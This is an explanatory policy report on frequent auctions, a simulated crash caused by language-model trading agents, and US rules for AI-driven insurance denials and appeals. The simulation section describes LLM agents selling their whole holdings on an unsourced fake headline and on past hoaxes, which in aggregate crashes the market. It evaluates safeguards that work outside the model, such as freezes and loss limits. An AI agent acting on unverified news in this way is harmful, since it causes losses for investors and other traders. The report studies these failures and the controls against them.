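Interval auctions go further by changing what traders gain from speed. In the earlier example, a fund worth $200.10 was still on offer at $200.00, and the first buyer to arrive gained ten cents a share. If the exchange instead collects orders for a tenth of a second and fills them together at one price, a buyer gains nothing by arriving a microsecond earlier. Buyers must outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $200.10, and the market maker often has time to cancel the old offer.

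Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent auctions as a remedy for the race to trade fastest. Without the race, liquidity in large British shares would cost about a sixth less. In a laboratory market, Aldrich and López Vargas found better liquidity with frequent auctions than with continuous trading.

Experience on real exchanges is less encouraging. Taiwan's stock exchange shortened the interval between its auctions from 25 to 5 seconds between 2010 and 2014, then switched to continuous trading in 2020. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* reports that after the switch, liquidity improved for small and medium-sized companies and their prices reflected information better, while large companies' prices became only a little more accurate. Faster traders took more of the benefit, and individual investors lost more on shares in smaller companies.

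The auctions proposed to end the speed race would run every 0.1 to 1 second, much more often than Taiwan's did. Nobody yet knows the best interval. If it is too short, some of the speed race remains, and if it is too long, prices go out of date. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites an estimate by Fricke and Gerig that a few seconds would be best for a typical large US share.

Several European exchanges also hold interval auctions, but the EU's securities regulator found in 2019 that 99.9% of the orders in them took their prices from other markets. These auctions therefore cannot show how well the method would work in place of continuous trading. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) notes that continuous trading on public exchanges declined between 2022 and 2025, while frequent auctions gained business. The regulator asked for new evidence on these auctions in April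 2026.

Major exchanges had not adopted the proposal by early 2024, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). They have a reason not to, because they earn money by selling traders faster access.

Even if auctions remove the reward for speed, they might not prevent crashes, because they do not create more buyers when many traders want to sell. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) argues from a mathematical model that auctions would do little for market stability unless they took place only about once an hour.

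### A simulated crash that the exchange pause missed

These safeguards mostly predate trading by language models, which react to news as well as prices and may take minutes to decide. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined how well existing protections would work against a crash caused by such agents. They first used FARSIGHT, their framework for assessing trading agents, to rate 15 designs from academic papers. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. Seven had published code, none of which enforced a loss limit outside the model.

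Next, Wang and Saxena gave 108 descriptions of a market to GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, three times each. The model always held 300 shares. In half of the cases, it saw an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

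The models also fell for hoaxes from the past. All three sold every time they saw a fake press release that had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 2000. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when it saw a false 2013 report that Barack Obama had been injured in an attack, and many of its replies identified the report as a hoax. In a version that replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. Gemini had apparently drawn on memory of the incident rather than assessed whether the report was credible.

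The researchers then used these decisions to control hundreds of agents in a simulated market for one share with a true value of $100. Other traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times, and sold its whole holding in one order. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a crash and ran each setting 50 times.

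On its own, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. It caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% with 200. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever of the three models controlled them. Within four minutes the agents had placed more sell orders than the other traders could absorb.

In a second experiment, without false news, a large seller pushed the price down by 9.2%, about as far as in 2010. When 400 DeepSeek agents were also trading, the price fell by 17.3%, because DeepSeek tended to sell after large losses. With the same number of Gemini agents, it fell by only 10.8%. Luna agents had no effect because Luna did not trade on price changes alone.

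Wang and Saxena tested an exchange pause modeled on Limit Up-Limit Down and three controls on the agents themselves. An automatic freeze stopped the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. A loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%, and agents under this control also could not hold more than 300 shares. The third control required a second source before an agent could act on news.

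| Safeguard, with 400 DeepSeek agents | Average deepest fall after the false headline | Average deepest fall after the large sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never started in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. Its limits follow the average price of the last five minutes, and the agents' selling was spread over about four. If the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower limit drops to $91.96, just below the price. A sudden drop to $92 would have hit a limit of about $95. In the simulation, the limits blocked some trades at very low prices, which made the fall slightly smaller, but the price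 never stayed at a limit for the 15 seconds needed to start a pause.

The automatic freeze worked better because it responded to the fall within a minute, without waiting for a language model. But it also stopped agents when there was no shock, on average 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times an hour with 400 Gemini agents. A less sensitive trigger reduced these false alarms.

The loss limit worked because it only stopped agents from trading. When Wang and Saxena instead made agents sell after a 3% loss, as automatic stop orders do for many investors, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their own limits.

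A freeze could also trap investors in a share whose price should fall. To check this, the researchers lowered the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of that value, and the agents' owners lost less.

The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. The simulation models a share that few people trade, and a market five times as deep needed roughly five times as many agents to crash. When agents decided at intervals that varied from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 caused one in 97%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

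The simulated pause was also simpler than the real one. Real limits move only after the average has changed by at least 1%, so they follow a falling price less closely. A real pause might therefore have started in some of these runs. The three models were not the strongest available by late 2026, and stronger ones might be less likely to act on an unsourced headline. Luna held its shares in nearly all cases with the false 2013 report or a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and its stated reason was usually the need for confirmation.

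The comparison between safeguards is more reliable than the exact numbers. Wang and Saxena tested 15 settings, varying the speed of decisions, the depth of the market, the mix of models and other conditions. In all of them, the freeze and the loss limit kept the deepest fall within 1.1 percentage points of the deepest fall without agents. But every agent tested had both controls. On a real exchange, each broker or owner would have to install them, and agents without them could still sell as prices fell.

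## Which rules could limit escalation in claims and appeals?

Most US law on AI in medical claims concerns how an insurer reaches a single denial. It rarely limits how many denials an insurer's new rule can produce in a day, and it barely regulates the software that hospitals, billing firms and patients use to contest them. Market rules limit both sides of a trade. Some of those limits would suit claims and appeals, but others would make patients wait.

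### The rules in force in December 2026

Several states prohibit insurers from denying care based on software alone. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes laws in Arizona and Maryland that forbid using AI as the sole basis for finding care medically unnecessary, and a Texas law that requires human oversight of such denials. Nebraska and California have similar laws. According to KFF, Utah requires insurers to disclose that they use AI, California requires periodic checks of its accuracy, and the Texas insurance commissioner can inspect the software at any time.

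| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Likely effect on escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on AI denials | Insurers under state regulation | A person makes or reviews the decision to deny | Slows denials only if that person reads the file |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Medicare Advantage insurers | Software must consider the patient's circumstances, and a health professional reviews medical denials | The same |
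| Federal prior authorization rule | Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and federal marketplace insurers | Specific reasons for denials, yearly figures, electronic exchange from January 2027, and (except on the marketplace) faster decisions | Speeds up each round but may prevent some disputes |

How much a human reviewer slows things down depends on the time spent on each file. Suppose an insurer's software proposes 2,000 denials a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 60 people a full day. At ten seconds each, one person could finish within the day. In either case, the insurer could say that a clinician had reviewed every denial. The plaintiffs suing Cigna allege that its physicians spent less than ten seconds on each. A state could make a human review requirement more meaningful by having insurers publish how often reviewers reject the software's proposals, since a reviewer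 who never rejects any is probably just signing them.

The state laws also don't cover many denials. Most workers with insurance through an employer are in self-insured plans, where the employer pays the claims itself, and federal law generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Many of the state laws cover only decisions about medical need, so they may not apply when software rejects a claim for a missing form. In a survey cited by the National Health Law Program, about 8–12% of plans said they used AI to support denials, far fewer than said they used it for approvals.

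Federal officials can still act against a self-insured plan or the company that runs it. KFF describes a Department of Labor case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without considering each patient's medical need. The company settled and set up a fund to compensate members, but this came too late to prevent the denials.

The federal prior authorization rule does more to change the exchange between the two sides. An insurer must now give a specific reason for each denial. According to Manatt, this can mean citing the coverage criteria or describing how the documents fell short. A doctor's office can use the reason to decide what to send next, and appeal-writing software can use it to choose what to argue. The dispute should end sooner if the missing document exists, but the software can also use the reason to make a weak appeal look better.

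Under the same rule, insurers publish denial and overturn rates for all services combined. *Public prior authorization data short on insight*, from Becker's Payer Issues, notes that Massachusetts and Washington provide figures by type of service. A regulator would need at least that much detail to notice that a single denial rule had gone wrong.

### Can Washington override the state laws?

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency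 Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The National Health Law Program argues that an executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the state rules on AI denials still applied in early December 2026.

Congress could override state AI laws, and in September senators were negotiating a draft that would do so, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The FRONTIER Act in the House is narrower. It would stop states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers, such as outside audits, but would leave in place rules for companies that use AI. An insurer that buys its reviewing software is clearly a user, but one that builds its own could also count as a developer if courts read the word broadly. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, wants state laws that are more protective to survive in any case.

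State insurance regulation has some extra protection because, under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law does not override it unless that law specifically relates to insurance. A broad AI statute might therefore leave many of the denial laws in force, though insurers would probably challenge that in court.

States have mostly continued to regulate AI. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported that they were increasingly doing so despite the president's warning, and PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) described a move from general AI laws towards rules for coverage decisions. Colorado, however, replaced its original act, which covered AI in health care decisions and gave people a right to appeal them, with a law based mainly on notice. It did so after Elon Musk's company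 xAI and the Justice Department sued, but before any court ruled. The privacy group EPIC says the new law drops many safety and testing requirements. Lawsuits and political pressure may therefore weaken a state law even if nobody overrides it.

### Fees, page limits and batches

A refundable fee makes weak cases expensive to file. Suppose a firm that appeals denials for clients had to deposit $100 for each external review and got it back if the reviewer overturned the denial. The firm would lose an average of $80 on a case with a 20% chance of winning and $20 on one with an 80% chance. After the British financial ombudsman introduced a refundable fee, complaints filed through representatives fell by 92%.

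The same idea could apply to insurers. An insurer now pays for the external review whether it wins or loses. If it also paid $100 for each reversal, defending a poor denial would cost more than defending a good one. Patients who file for themselves should pay nothing.

A $100 deposit would deter some good cases about small sums, as happened in Britain. A firm that keeps 30% of what it recovers would take a case with an 80% chance of winning only if at least $83 were at stake. The deposit would also need an exception to the federal limit of $25 on filing fees for external review.

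This fee would affect only a small share of disputes, because few reach external review. Charging for internal appeals is a worse idea, because the insurer would decide whether its opponent got the money back. Department of Labor rules also already forbid employer plans to charge for an appeal. A page limit makes more sense at that stage. In the contest over a $1,000 claim, both sides wrote four times as much once they had software, and neither gained from it. A limit of, say, five pages of argument plus the relevant medical records would prevent much of this. A patient with a complicated illness might need more room, so the reviewer should be able to ask for more pages.

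Batching similar cases saves work by letting a reviewer answer a shared question once. For example, if an insurer refuses 300 MRI scans because the patients have not had an X-ray, reviewing each case separately for half an hour takes 150 hours. If one reviewer instead spends ten hours deciding whether the X-ray requirement is medically sound, and then five minutes on each patient's record, the batch takes 35 hours.

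There is little evidence on how batching would work for denials. The new rules for arbitration of medical bills allow batches of up to 50 services, but no results exist yet, and cheaper filing could attract more disputes. Batching also puts more money at stake in each contest. A batch of 300 scans at $1,000 each puts $300,000 in dispute, and without a page limit the two sides may spend as much on it as they would have spent on 300 separate contests. Patients with unusual facts could lose along with everyone else, so they should be able to leave the batch or appeal again on their own.

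### Tests and limits for new denial rules

An insurer should test a new rule before using it to deny anything, and the simplest test is to run it on old requests. Independent clinicians need to judge those requests afresh, because comparing the rule's results with the original decisions would not reveal wrongful denials that the rule repeats. Mello and colleagues warn that software can learn to repeat such denials. They also report that many insurers do not document how accurate their models are, so this testing would be a large change for some of them.

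The insurer could then apply the rule to 5% of requests for a few weeks. A fault that would wrongly deny 2,000 requests a day at full scale would deny about 100 at this stage.

A kill switch adds a limit that works even if no one notices the fault. If the insurer expects a rule to deny 200 requests a day, the software could stop issuing denials under it after 400 in a day and return to the previous version. A faulty rule that denied 2,000 a day, spread evenly around the clock, would reach that limit in about five hours. Knight Capital had no such check comparing what its program was doing with what it was supposed to do.

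Hospitals and billing firms need limits too. Their software should never have two open appeals against the same denial, and it should stop if it files more appeals in a day than the client has denials. These checks would stop a broken program from overwhelming the other side with appeals, but they would not end escalation between two well-run programs.

No published study seems to have tested such limits in health insurance. The argument for them relies on failures in trading and on simulations in which controls on the agents worked better than pausing the whole exchange. A false alarm does little harm, though, because it delays an insurer's savings from a new rule by only a few days, and patients keep getting decisions under the old rule.

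### A pause triggered by overturned denials

Tracking how often denials are reversed on appeal might catch a rule that denies the wrong requests, even if it denies the expected number and so stays within a daily limit. Suppose an insurer usually reverses 50% of appealed denials, and a regulator reviews the appeals under each rule in groups of 200. If the insurer reversed more than 60% of the denials in a group, it would have to stop using that rule to deny care.

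The rate will vary by chance even if the rule has not become any worse. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. The limit is ten points above the usual rate, almost three standard errors away. A rule with a true overturn rate of 50% will therefore exceed it only about once in 550 groups.

False alarms become likely when the regulator watches hundreds of rules. With 500 rules and 200 new appeals per rule each quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is about 60%, and the regulator should expect three or four a year. Checking after every appeal would produce still more, because the rate would have more opportunities to exceed the limit by chance.

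A higher limit would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more bad rules:

| True overturn rate under the rule | Chance of a pause with a 60% limit | Chance of a pause with a 65% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |
| 60% | 47% | 6% |
| 65% | 92% | 47% |
| 70% | Over 99% | 93% |

The limit also has to fit the type of insurance. In 2025, the average overturn rate in KFF's figures was 67% for Medicare Advantage and 43% for the federal marketplace. A single limit of 60% would suspend ordinary Medicare Advantage rules and miss many marketplace rules that had become much worse. But comparing each insurer only with its own past would allow one that has always denied too much to continue.

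A bigger weakness is that this kind of trigger is slow. At the Medicare Advantage appeal rate of 11.5%, it takes about 1,700 denials to produce 200 appeals. On the federal marketplace, where people appeal about three in every 1,000 denied claims, it takes about 67,000. At the marketplace rate, a rule that wrongly denied 2,000 claims a day would run for more than a month before it produced enough appeals, and the insurer would then have weeks to decide them. The trigger is better at finding a rule that is persistently too strict than at stopping a sudden failure.

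### Choosing cases to move the rate

Both sides could influence the overturn rate without changing how good the denials are. Suppose 200 patients denied under a bad rule would appeal, and 130 of them deserve to win, which would make the overturn rate 65%. If the insurer quietly approves 30 of the strongest cases in peer-to-peer calls before they become formal appeals, it reverses 100 of the remaining 170, or 59%. Those 30 patients are better off, but the rule still applies to patients who don't get a call.

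The insurer decides internal appeals itself, so it could also lower the rate by rejecting more of them. In this example, wrongly upholding 11 denials would bring the rate down to 59.5%. This is the worst flaw in the idea, because a safeguard for patients would give the insurer a reason to reject good appeals. The automatic outside review in Medicare Advantage makes that riskier for the insurer, but other patients would have to request outside review themselves, and few do. An insurer could also split one rule into ten nearly identical ones, so that each took ten times as long to reach 200 appeals.

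Hospitals can raise the reversal rate by choosing which denials to appeal. Suppose 250 denials under an ordinary rule are ready for appeal, and half deserve reversal. If hospitals drop the 50 weakest appeals, they win 125 out of 200, or 62.5%, and the rule is suspended even though it is no worse than before. Hospitals could do this even without intending to, because they already buy software that predicts which appeals will succeed, and using it would have the same effect. A hospital could also raise the rate by leaving a document out of the original request and sending it with the appeal.

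Appeals that are easy to file can also prevent a pause. If billing firms added 100 hopeless appeals to the 200 under the bad rule, the overturn rate would drop from 65% to 43%, which is too low to trigger the pause.

I would use the overturn rate as an alert rather than let it suspend a rule by itself. When a rule's rate passes the limit, independent clinicians should review a random sample of perhaps 100 denials made under it, including ones that nobody appealed, and suspend the rule if too many were wrong.

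Neither side can choose which denials end up in that sample. With three or four false alarms a year across 500 rules, the extra work would be only a few hundred files.

### Who waits, and who could run the pause

Pausing only denials spares patients the wait that a full stop would cause, but the insurer then pays for some care it could properly have refused. The insurer should bear that cost because it chose the rule, can fix it, and can spread the loss over many members, whereas a patient cannot get back a missed month of treatment. If a rule normally denies 50 scans a day at $1,500 each, a three-day pause would cost the insurer at most $225,000. Members would eventually pay part of this through their premiums.

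Automatic approval can harm patients. Unnecessary spinal surgery can do lasting damage, so for risky treatments a clinician should decide each case from the full record, within the usual deadline. For care already given, the insurer could pay at once and recover the money if the rule turned out to be sound. Large hospitals could manage the repayment, but a small practice might need to repay in installments.

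No one can see all medical disputes the way a stock exchange can see all the trading on its own systems. CMS oversees Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the federal marketplace, the Department of Labor oversees private employers' plans, and states regulate insurance sold within their borders. Clearinghouses, which pass electronic claims between providers and insurers, handle claims from many companies but do not see most appeals. One of the largest, Change Healthcare, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, so rival insurers might not want it to police them.

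The most practical place to limit escalation is at the insurer. Large insurers also process claims for self-insured employers, so a limit in their software could protect workers not covered by state law. Regulators would need access to the logs to check that the limit worked. They could also keep a shared list of suspended rules and the software products that applied them, so that when one insurer found a fault, others using the same software would know to look for it.

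Large customers can demand such protections without a new law. In September 2026, Connecticut set rules for insurers' use of AI in its employees' health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). Private employers could also put testing and reporting requirements in their contracts. They already have a legal duty to monitor the companies that run their plans, though KFF notes that courts have rarely applied that duty to health coverage.

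### What Texas learned from exempting reliable doctors

Rules could also waive prior approval where insurers nearly always grant it. Under a 2021 Texas law, a doctor no longer needs an insurer's prior approval for a particular service if the insurer has approved at least 90% of the doctor's requests for it. The exemption, known as a "gold card", removes both the request and any dispute over it.

Few Texas doctors received the exemption. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) says fewer than 4% of physicians qualified. A presentation on the Texas results for the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, shows that 74% of the providers who had enough requests to be evaluated received the exemption. These figures can both be right, because an insurer only evaluated doctors who had sent it at least five requests for the same service within six months. A surgeon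 who performed an operation eight times in that period, on patients covered by four insurers, might have sent each insurer only two requests.

In 2025 Texas extended the period to a year. The Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill says the shorter window had kept doctors from qualifying. The state's insurers also expect the longer period to make qualifying easier, according to the Texas Association of Health Plans' *89th Legislative Session Highlights* (2025). The presentation had also suggested changes such as defining services more broadly and combining a doctor's requests across an insurer's affiliated companies.

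More requests also make the test fairer:

| Doctor's true approval rate | Chance of reaching 90% with 5 requests | Chance with 20 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 92% |
| 80% | 33% | 21% |

With only five requests, a doctor would fail after a single denial, so almost a quarter of very reliable doctors would fail by bad luck. A third of the less reliable ones would pass.

Insurers, and the people who pay premiums, carry the risk that an exempt doctor will start ordering unnecessary care. In an example from the Texas Department of Insurance, an insurer could not rescind an exemption based on requests up to June 30, 2025, until January 2027. A Texas-licensed physician also has to make the decision to rescind. The state will now collect yearly data on exemptions, which may show whether doctors' behavior changes once they are exempt.

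The Hospitalist reports that the law applies only to state-regulated insurers, about a fifth of the Texas market. Exemptions also make other safeguards harder to run, because denial rates rise when routine requests are no longer counted. For example, if an insurer denies 100 of 1,000 requests, exempting doctors who account for 400 of the requests but only 20 of the denials would raise its denial rate from 10% to about 13%.

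### Shared requirements and late answers

Many disputes could be avoided if both sides knew what the insurer needed. From January 2027, the federal rule requires insurers to offer an electronic connection through which a doctor's software can check whether a service needs approval, find out which documents to send, and submit the request. In the ear surgery case, the software could have attached the hearing test at the start. In April, CMS (2026) proposed extending much of this to drugs. A related proposal would bind both sides by setting one technical standard for all health plans, providers and clearinghouses that exchange these requests electronically.

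The connection will also make requests easier to send, and doctors' software could learn to write notes that fit the published criteria whether or not the patient meets them. Insurers could respond by demanding more evidence. Sharing the record itself should help, because original test results are harder to tailor than a written summary. But patients would give up some privacy, and small practices without suitable software may have to use slower methods.

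In 2025 a group of insurers voluntarily pledged to give more instant approvals by 2027 and to have medical professionals review clinical denials. But *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that less than a year later some insurers had declined to sign an update. Doctors' groups have pushed for exemptions from review, while the National Health Law Program, speaking for patients, wants states to keep enforceable limits on automated denials.

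None of these measures helps a patient whose insurer does not answer. Under federal rules, a missed deadline in Medicare Advantage or Medicaid managed care counts as a denial that the patient can appeal. Michigan instead treats a late answer from the insurers it regulates as an approval. This removes the reward for delay and requires insurers to cover requests that they were too backlogged to answer on time.

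A rule that approves requests by default when an insurer misses a deadline could reward filers for flooding the insurer. Suppose an insurer can properly review 1,000 requests a day and automated filers send 1,500. If the extra 500 win by default, filers have a reason to send even more, as some insurers say has happened in medical arbitration. The insurer's easiest defense would be to deny everything just before the deadline, which would comply with the rule but leave patients no better off.

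Approval by default is safer when it applies only to complete requests for routine care and a person decides on risky treatments. A bulk filer that suddenly sends far more requests than usual could lose automatic approval for the excess, but its patients should still get an answer on time. The insurer would also have to give a specific reason for every denial and submit a random sample of them to outside review, so that it could not avoid the rule by denying requests without reading them.
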